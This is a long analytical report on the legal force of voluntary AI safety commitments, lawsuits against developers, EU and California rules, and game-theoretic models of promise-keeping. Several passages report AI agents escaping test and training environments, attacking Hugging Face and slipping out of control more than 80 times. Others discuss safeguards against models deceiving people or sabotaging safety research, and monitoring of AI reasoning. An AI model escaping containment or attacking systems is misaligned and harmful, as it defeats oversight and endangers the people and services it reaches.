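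The signatories promised to establish a common framework for testing frontier models, but they set no date and did not settle what the framework would contain, so no one could say when a government had broken this promise. They also committed to ensuring compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which lets each government determine the extent of its own obligation. The promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers comes closest to meeting the test because it is fairly definite. Even so, a government could dispute which risks are systemic and how much protection from retaliation is enough, and under the Commission's principles the doubt would be resolved in its favour.

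The circumstances also count against legal force. Companies signed the same document as governments, which suggests a political statement. The governments could also have made a binding agreement instead. In 1986 an ICJ chamber declined to treat a statement by Mali's president as binding. He had told a journalist that Mali would accept the findings of an African mediation commission on its border with Burkina Faso. The chamber reasoned that nothing had prevented the two neighbours from making an ordinary agreement, whereas France in 1974 had been addressing the world at large. The governments in Paris were in Mali's position, because they were negotiating a common text and knew how to make AI commitments binding. The Council of Europe had opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024.

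A government is also unlikely to acquire a legal duty by endorsing similar language at summit after summit. Bolivia argued before the ICJ that decades of Chilean statements about negotiating Bolivian access to the Pacific had together created a duty to negotiate. In 2018 the Court found that none of these statements created an obligation, and it rejected the argument that they could do so cumulatively.

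Even if a government's public promise were legally binding, the government would be hard to sue, because the International Court of Justice hears a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The doctrine that such promises can bind is useful mainly for drafting them. If a head of government plainly announced that the country would license no model above a stated threshold before a stated date, other states would have a serious argument that the announcement was legally binding.

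### Why a company's promise raises a different question

This reasoning does not apply to OpenAI or Google, because it depends on the capacity of states to take on obligations under international law. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952), Britain argued before the ICJ that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was also a treaty between the two governments, because the League of Nations had helped to bring it about. The Court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company.

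The legal effect of a company's promise depends on whether some national law gives anyone a claim. Contract law usually doesn't. In the United States and Britain, a promise generally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in exchange, and nobody gave the companies anything for signing in Seoul. A person who relied on a promise and suffered a loss as a result can sometimes recover anyway, but would have to show what they did because of the promise.

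A promise can have legal effects under other branches of law even without a contract. A court may ask whether the promise misled customers or investors, or whether it shows what a careful company would have done. A legislature may also copy the promise into a statute.

### Customers, investors and injured people

Consumer-protection law forbids a company to mislead people about its safety tests, though it doesn't require the company to advertise them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal ban on deceptive practices, and state attorneys general enforce state bans.

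The legal effect of a company's statement again depends heavily on its wording. Courts usually dismiss vague self-praise as "puffery", on which no reasonable customer would rely, and take checkable statements of fact more seriously. Promises about the future fall in between. If a company promises to publish a safety framework next year and then doesn't, it has not necessarily deceived anyone, unless it never meant to publish. But if it says "we follow our framework" while ignoring it, it has misstated a present fact. The Seoul commitments are therefore less useful to a plaintiff than companies' later statements that they have kept them.

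Florida tested this route in June 2026, when it became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The filing opens with a screenshot of the company's parental-controls page, as the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) noted, and the first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads "Not so." The state quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to families, and presents both as part of a marketing campaign for a product that Florida considers unreliable and dangerous. Four of the ten counts concern deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, and others concern negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported.

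Much of this is ordinary advertising, but one reported allegation concerns something closer to a safety commitment. According to the news site Tokenfeed, Florida alleges that OpenAI gave 1 to 2 percent of its computing power to safety after promising 20 percent. It is much easier to plead that a company broke a numerical promise than that safety was not "core", which nobody can measure.

Companies can be sued over their warnings as well as their assurances. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, all advocacy groups, ask a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They cite executives' statements about the danger, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance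 that things go very badly. The groups argue that the developers know the risk and have no realistic plan to prevent the harm.

Securities law encourages companies to disclose their risks. A company that offers shares to the US public must file a registration statement, and under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 buyers can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving that the company meant to deceive. Anthropic accordingly warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In a November amendment, which the advocacy groups quote, the company added that a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could underwrite. An investor who has read that warning will struggle to claim that the company hid the danger.

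Investors have also had trouble enforcing corporate promises of good conduct. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's own ethics rules, shareholders argued that its published code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such codes are aspirational. Safety frameworks are more exact than most ethics codes because they contain thresholds and procedures. A company that skipped the tests in its framework but told investors it had applied the framework would have a weaker defense than Hewlett-Packard had.

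In a negligence case, an injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Commitments that many companies share can help establish what counts as reasonable care. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm after their crews missed weather warnings because the tugs had no working radios. The court held the owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can demand more. A claimant could cite the Seoul text to argue that careful developers assess severe risks before release, even in a case against a developer that never signed it.

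Plaintiffs have already based related arguments on a developer's own conduct. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a product-defect claim based partly on OpenAI's removal of safety measures it had once considered essential. Florida is asking a state court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. But US courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence rather than letting them set the legal standard by themselves. Otherwise a company with demanding rules would be easier to sue than one with none, and lawyers would advise their clients to promise less.

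### Promises written into contracts

A customer with enough bargaining power can make a voluntary promise binding by writing it into a contract. A government agency that buys access to a model could require the developer to follow its own published safety framework, and could cancel the contract or claim damages if the developer did not. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly bills the government while lying about a requirement that matters to the contract can also owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The Justice Department announced in 2021 that it would use the act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

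Officials can bargain for safety commitments in other ways too. OpenAI needed clearance from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for its 2025 corporate restructuring. In return, Bonta obtained a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI had also promised internal governance of its safety framework in Seoul, but not to any particular party. Officials rarely have the leverage Bonta had, because few companies need a public official's permission to reorganise.

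### One promise from Seoul to Brussels and Sacramento

Legislation is the most complete form of hardening, and the promise to publish a safety framework has moved furthest toward it. Within 18 months of the Seoul summit, the European Union and California had both made rules centered on such frameworks.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter undertake to write a framework, keep it up to date and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. They also undertake to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which closely resembles the Seoul promise to stop.

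The code is backed by a binding law, the EU's AI Act. The act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Following the code is one way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign the code, but it has the same duties under the act and must show by other means that it meets them.

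These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

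California regulated developers more directly with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Since January 2026, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

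| | Seoul commitments | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None intended | Code voluntary, act binding | Binding |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company, subject to review by the Commission | The company |
| Who receives the framework | The public | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary | The public, with redactions for trade secrets and security |
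| Duty to stop | Promise not to develop or deploy above the company's own threshold | Code signatories proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable; the Commission can order a recall | Only what the company's own framework imposes |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's SB 53 makes publication compulsory but keeps the weakness of the Seoul text by letting companies choose their own thresholds. It adds liability for companies that depart from what they publish. It also forbids developers to make misleading statements about their compliance, as Fortune (2026) noted in its account of an early dispute over the law.

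In that dispute, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that under the framework this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Before SB 53, this would have been an argument about the company's reputation, but now the meaning of OpenAI's framework can determine whether it broke the law. OpenAI's lawyers therefore have a reason to make the next version clearer or less demanding.

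It is uncertain how much of this hardening the Seoul summit caused. California's legislators noted in the act that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough. This supports the view that a voluntary practice helped bring about the law. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before anyone signed in Seoul, so the legislators might have had the same practice to copy without the summit.

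### The White House Joint Commitment

The United States government chose a pledge not backed by statute. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball summarised it as a four-point plan. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, along with staff with the authority to keep models from hacking into systems. They also promised outside assessments and a board-level committee to review reports on the controls.

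President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but American courts have declined to enforce promises on that basis. In *Mills v. Wyman* (1825), a Massachusetts court considered a father's promise to pay a stranger who had nursed his dying adult son. The judges thought the father ought to pay but refused to make him, because a moral obligation was not enough to create a contract.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI is one page long and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather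 than company leaders. The president's adviser David Sacks argued that security laws would punish negligent companies anyway. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

Both sides of that exchange leave out consumer law. If a signatory falsely told customers that independent auditors had checked its controls, a regulator could act before any model caused damage. But when Trump listed the agencies that would pursue wrongdoing, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which routinely punishes companies that mislead the public. State attorneys general do not need the president's approval to enforce their own laws, and seven weeks later one attorney general sued a signatory.

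### What California pleads against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta filed the state's suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two laws named on its title page, the Unfair Competition Law and the civil code's public nuisance provision. SB 53 is not named there, but it could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business acts and so lets a plaintiff base a claim on the breach of another statute.

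California's nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so the state could bring it against a company that had never signed or published anything about safety. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as blocking a road or polluting the air. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards while experimenting with them, and tested them in an environment they could escape.

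California alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public by assuring them that it ran its experiments under strict control, with robust monitoring and in secure environments. It adds that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". For these allegations, the state relies on the company's descriptions of its own practices and does not invoke the Seoul commitments or the White House pledge.

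That choice fits the doctrine, because evidence can disprove a statement about the present such as "We monitor our tests constantly." To show that OpenAI broke its Seoul promise, California would first have to establish which risk threshold the company had set for itself and whether the model had crossed it.

California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. Attorney General Bonta is seeking money and a court order to stop the risky activities (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

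The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, calculated this way, against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A company's exposure therefore grows each time it repeats a false assurance, and a false safety claim on a widely read product page could lead to far larger penalties than a commitment signed at a summit.

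## Theory: when promises without sanctions are kept

A signatory that breaks an AI declaration will rarely be held liable in court, so it needs other reasons to keep its promise. Political scientists and economists have modeled what those reasons might be and the conditions under which they are strong enough. Whether OpenAI or the government of Japan meets those conditions is an empirical question.

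### Why governments and companies choose soft law

In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) described informal agreements as the most common and least studied form of international cooperation. Governments use treaties to make promises more credible, because a treaty stakes a country's reputation on keeping its word. Lipson argued that governments often prefer to put less of their reputation at risk. With an informal agreement, they avoid a visible pledge and a fight over ratification. They can also conclude it quickly and quietly, and change or abandon it later.

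One of Lipson's examples is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would withdraw its missiles from Turkey. A treaty would have required the Senate's consent and far more time than either side had. The United States had removed the missiles by the following spring.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, added that soft law is easier to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty and helps parties with different aims to compromise. It also suits uncertain subjects, because the parties don't have to foresee how a court might later read each clause. AI agreements illustrate these advantages. Three governments joined the Paris Call within a day of its publication, whereas negotiators spent about two years on the Council of Europe's AI convention. The companies that train the models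 could also sign the Paris Call.

Domestic politics and power also affect whether states choose informal arrangements. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argued that states may choose an informal arrangement because they could not get a formal one approved at home. A US president, for example, needs the support of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. When states disagree about how formal an arrangement should be, power helps decide which of them prevail. In AI, that favours the United States and China, since a treaty without them would leave out most of the leading developers.

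These theories explain why states choose soft law but leave open whether states keep the promises they make that way. The theories also went untested for a long time. Two decades after Lipson published his ideas, Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of them.

Soft law also makes states' promises less credible, a serious drawback when international law offers few ways to enforce them. Yet states often choose soft law, or leave monitoring and dispute settlement out of their agreements. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that they do so because penalties between states are wasteful. When a court orders a builder to pay damages, the customer receives the money, but when a state loses its reputation for keeping its word, nobody receives what it lost. Two governments that expect one of them to break a promise occasionally may therefore prefer a weaker promise, because less is lost when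 it is broken.

### High compliance with shallow promises

States keep most of their treaties even though other states seldom punish them for breaches. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that enforcement matters little, and that most breaches come from unclear wording or a lack of means to comply. In their 1996 article *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states keep most of their treaties but rejected the Chayeses' conclusion.

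Their argument depends on the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it moves states away from what they would have done without it. States gain little by breaking a shallow agreement, so they keep it without any threat of punishment. As an agreement gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows, and so does the penalty needed to prevent it. Near-perfect compliance without sanctions may therefore show only that the negotiators chose easy targets, which is the same selection effect occurring when the parties write the text.

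The US–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 on strategic arms, for example, froze missile launchers at the number the two countries had already built or begun to build. Both largely complied but kept fitting more warheads to each missile, which the agreement allowed. The New Delhi declaration on AI is even shallower, since a government could endorse it without changing anything.

Downs and colleagues left open the possibility that some well-kept agreements are deep. Their argument also does not make compliance a good measure of depth. A country that promises to cut a pollutant by 50 percent and cuts it by 20 percent has broken its promise, but it has still done more than a country that promised 2 percent and delivered it.

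Defenders of shallow agreements answer that such agreements can deepen. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained no binding cuts. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. A weak first agreement can give the parties a common way of measuring, a habit of reporting, and some evidence about who keeps their word. Supporters of the Paris Call hope for roughly the same from its common framework for testing models.

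The problem that Downs and colleagues identified remains when commitments deepen, because a deeper promise is more tempting to break. Trade negotiators responded by strengthening enforcement as tariffs fell. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization removed that veto in 1995. The veto returned in practice in December 2019, when the organisation's appeal body lost its quorum. A losing government can now block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The history of ozone and trade therefore supports starting small only if the parties later add monitoring and penalties.

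### A model with two developers

A small model makes these arguments exact. Suppose two AI developers have each promised to run a month of safety tests before releasing a model. Either one gains 1, in some unit of profit, by skipping the tests while the other keeps its promise. Outsiders detect a breach with probability *p*. If they do, the offender loses *r* in reputation, through lost customers, recruits and goodwill with regulators, and pays any formal sanction *s*. A developer that cares only about expected profit keeps the promise if

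*p*(*r* + *s*) ≥ 1.

Suppose *r* is 3 and *s* is 0, so that a developer loses three times as much from exposure as it gains from cheating, and faces no formal penalty. If outsiders detect one breach in five, the expected loss from cheating is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than the gain of 1, so the developer cheats. If they detect half of all breaches, the expected loss is 1.5 and the developer keeps its promise. The developer breaks even when outsiders detect one breach in three.

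| Case | Gain from breaking | *p* | *r* | *s* | Expected cost | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation only, little detection | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | Fails |
| Verification added | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | Holds |
| Treaty sanction added instead | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 | Just holds |
| Verification and sanction | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | Holds |
| Gain doubles, verification only | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | Fails |
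| Gain doubles, verification and sanction | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | Holds |
| Gain quadruples, certain detection | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | Fails |

Verification raises *p* and doesn't require a treaty, since the parties to a voluntary declaration could let inspectors in. According to *Information and International Agreements* (2010), which draws on a dataset of nearly 200 treaties, missing information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. This would raise *p* if they can publish their findings without the company's approval, but otherwise *p* may hardly change.

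A treaty sanction adds *p* × *s*, so its effect depends on how likely a breach is to be detected. At a detection rate of one in five, a sanction of 2 is just enough for the promise to be kept. At one in twenty, the sanction would have to be 17. If nobody can detect a breach, no sanction is large enough. But a treaty may help even without a formal sanction if Lipson is right that governments stake more reputation on treaties. In the model, raising *r* from 3 to 5 has the same effect as adding a sanction of 2.

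The last rows of the table illustrate Downs and colleagues' argument with numbers. When the gain from cheating doubles, a promise that held under verification fails unless the parties add a sanction of at least 1. When the gain reaches 4, reputation cannot sustain the promise even if every breach is detected. This matters for AI because the commercial value of being first has probably grown since 2023. A company could keep a promise for two years and then break it because the gain from cheating had grown, even if the company was as honest as before.

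The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *p* or *r* for an AI company. The model also treats a company as a single calculating actor, but employees may refuse to skip a test or may tell a journalist that the company skipped it. Confidential channels for whistleblowers, such as those in the Paris Call, would raise *p* at little cost. Reputation also varies, since a developer that sells to banks has more to lose from a broken safety promise than one whose users chose it because its AI systems answer any request.

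### When a declaration alone is enough

The model so far is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by cheating unless something deters it. But the parties to a promise may want to keep it as long as the others do, and then their problem is whether they can trust each other to keep it.

Suppose the two developers agree to hold back their next models until they have jointly built better monitoring tools. The tools would let each sell a more trustworthy product and earn 2. A developer that drops out earns 1 from business as usual. The project needs both developers, so one that waits alone earns nothing.

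| What the developers do | Earlier model, before any penalty | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 2 each | 2 each |
| One breaks it | 3 for the breaker, 0 for the other | 1 for the breaker, 0 for the other |
| Both break it | 1 each | 1 each |

In the joint project, a developer that expects the other to wait should wait too, because waiting then earns it 2 and dropping out earns it 1. If it expects the other to drop out, it should also drop out, because waiting alone earns it 0. It is therefore stable for both to wait or for both to drop out, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do. If a developer puts the chance that the other will wait at *q*, waiting earns it 2*q* on average and dropping out earns it 1, so it waits if *q* is at least one half.

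A public declaration can raise *q* without any threat. If each developer puts *q* at 40 percent, waiting is worth 0.8 and both drop out. If a joint signing ceremony raises *q* to 70 percent, waiting is worth 1.4 and both wait. The ceremony works because it is public, so each developer knows about the other's promise and knows that the other knows about its own. Private assurances would raise *q* less effectively.

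The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise is weak evidence of intent if the party making it gains from being believed even when it plans to break it. If the example is changed so that a developer that drops out while the other waits earns 1.5, perhaps by picking up customers, both still prefer to wait if the other waits. But a developer that has already decided to drop out now benefits if the other waits, so it would sign the declaration too. Burdensome or risky acts, such as admitting inspectors or pausing first, are better evidence of intent.

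A declaration that would be enough for two developers may be too little for eight if the project fails whenever any one of them drops out. If each is 90 percent likely to wait, the chance that all of a developer's rivals wait is 90 percent with one rival but 48 percent with seven, which is below the one half needed.

### The proposal for agreed limits between laboratories

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a collective promise to the leading laboratories on 30 November 2026. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) quotes two principles from the OpenAI text of the same title. The first is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The second is that a laboratory should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before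 it passes each capability threshold.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Whether a declaration could achieve this depends on which of the two games the laboratories are in. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) takes the pessimistic view in its headline, but also reports that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. OpenAI's stated reason for wanting shared rules, that cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind, is consistent with either game. A company that would wait if the others did could give this reason, but so could a company in a prisoner's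 dilemma, since it too gains when its rivals slow down.

OpenAI's actions are better evidence. The company paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training environment, and Altman and Brockman wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost". These pauses suggest that the company will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. They are weak evidence that it would do so to honor an agreement, because each followed an incident that gave OpenAI its own reasons to stop.

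The proposal is still too vague for anyone to break. As Constantin noted, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that exceeded it. In the model's terms, *s* is zero and there is no breach to detect. Downes called the text a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is fair to the post itself. But a week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for an industry standard that would specify a first limit and what developers must achieve before going beyond it.

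Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Their claim was about detection, and a limit agreed among a few laboratories would need much less surveillance than a worldwide ban, at least while few organisations can afford to train the strongest models.

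#### The yardstick

Any limit needs a measure, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its perplexity is 2 if it gives the correct token a probability of one half every time, and 10 if it spreads probability evenly over ten candidates. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

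Pachocki argued that better prediction drives most new abilities, so perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, tracks general progress however the developer achieved it. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

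He published OpenAI's scores with the proposal and acknowledged that they show competitors where the company stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage. The disclosure is the kind of signal needed to answer Aumann's objection, because a company that wanted only to slow its rivals would have had less reason to accept that disadvantage.

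On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in kind. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists them:

- Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding good results.
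- Developers can move the number through the way they set up training or format the evaluation.
- A cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The figures in that summary support the complaint about reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on a broader index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores only 137. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.9 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

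Others found further ways to defeat the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, and so would look weaker than it is. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models are equally uncertain about a word, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into four, the second has half the loss per token. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character on a common text.

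That difference gives Anthropic a commercial reason to object, since a naive limit per token would stop its models sooner. But Kaplan's argument doesn't depend on trusting his company, because OpenAI's models show the same gap between loss and capability.

In the model, a measure that companies can game reduces the chance of detection more than it first appears to. Suppose inspectors catch every developer that crosses the loss limit, but half of the ways to gain an advantage leave the loss unchanged. A developer that wants the advantage will choose a way that the inspectors miss, so its chance of detection, *p*, is close to zero rather than one half. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) described this shift of effort and noted that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

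A flawed limit could still be useful. Reinforcement learning is not a perfect substitute for pretraining, so a developer that has to rely on it may well progress more slowly. Larsen and colleagues judged a simple perplexity limit to be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They considered it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it at least involves a concrete number. Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures would make a limit harder to evade, but it would also give laboratories more to disagree about before anyone could set one.

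### Whether more declarations weaken each one

The model treats each promise separately, although companies and governments have now signed many. By 2019 researchers had already counted 84 documents of AI ethics principles. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, a 2026 article, the Yale philosopher Floridi argues that the quantity is itself harmful. He compares declarations to money that loses value as more is issued. When governments issue more declarations without more enforcement, each one changes behavior less.

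Unlike the false alarms of the boy who cried wolf, warnings about AI concern a real danger. People stop responding because they have learned that nobody will act on the warnings. Officials and companies become cynical, while the public sees so much activity that it assumes someone is in charge. Campaigners spend time on declarations that they could have spent on laws. Floridi adds that some powerful actors encourage this clutter of declarations because it suits them. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, had similarly included "antagonists" among the roles hard and soft law can play towards each other.

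In the model, a large number of texts would lower *r*, the value of reputation. If half of all breaches are detected, the promise holds as long as *r* is at least 2. If journalists and customers grow so tired of AI pledges that *r* falls from 3 to 1.5, the expected loss from breaking the promise falls to 0.75, and the promise no longer holds. But more texts could also strengthen the promise. A company that has made the same promise in Seoul, Washington and Paris may look worse when it breaks it, and more organisations may be watching. The model does not show which effect is larger.

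Floridi supports the argument with psychological research on false alarms and with the digital industry's self-regulation between 2004 and 2019, when a series of codes and ethics boards changed little. That history fits the argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having many codes, because a single code without penalties would also have left the companies' incentives unchanged.

Floridi also writes that the claim would be refuted by evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. There is little such evidence internationally. The summits have not produced a treaty on frontier AI, and negotiators began work on the Council of Europe's convention before the Bletchley summit. National and European law developed differently. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul soon reappeared in a European code and a Californian statute. The summit may not have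 caused this, but the growing number of declarations evidently did not prevent the laws.

The Seoul case also tests Floridi's four indicators for telling useful soft law from empty soft law, which are a review or expiry clause, a timetable towards a binding instrument, specific duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting. Floridi considers them necessary for a text to lead to law, and finds that only the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, arguably qualify. The companies' Seoul commitments had specific duties, a deadline and a requirement to publish, but no timetable towards a binding instrument. Legislators still adopted the commitments' central idea, so the timetable can't be a necessary condition, although the indicators are a sensible checklist.

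The Paris Call is more demanding than the New Delhi declaration that preceded it, so the texts have not become steadily emptier either. The attack on Hugging Face came between the two and may explain the change better than anything in the earlier declarations. A direct test of Floridi's claim would compare how severely customers, investors and journalists punished similar breaches of an early and a late promise.

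## Studies of whether AI companies kept their commitments

Several groups have checked whether AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises, relying almost entirely on what the companies chose to publish. The most detailed study covers eight promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. These were pledges to one government, not international commitments, but they overlap heavily with the Seoul commitments and are the closest case that anyone has measured.

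### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed the voluntary White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on evidence published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: storing the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

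The average score was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points.

| Signed | Overall scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
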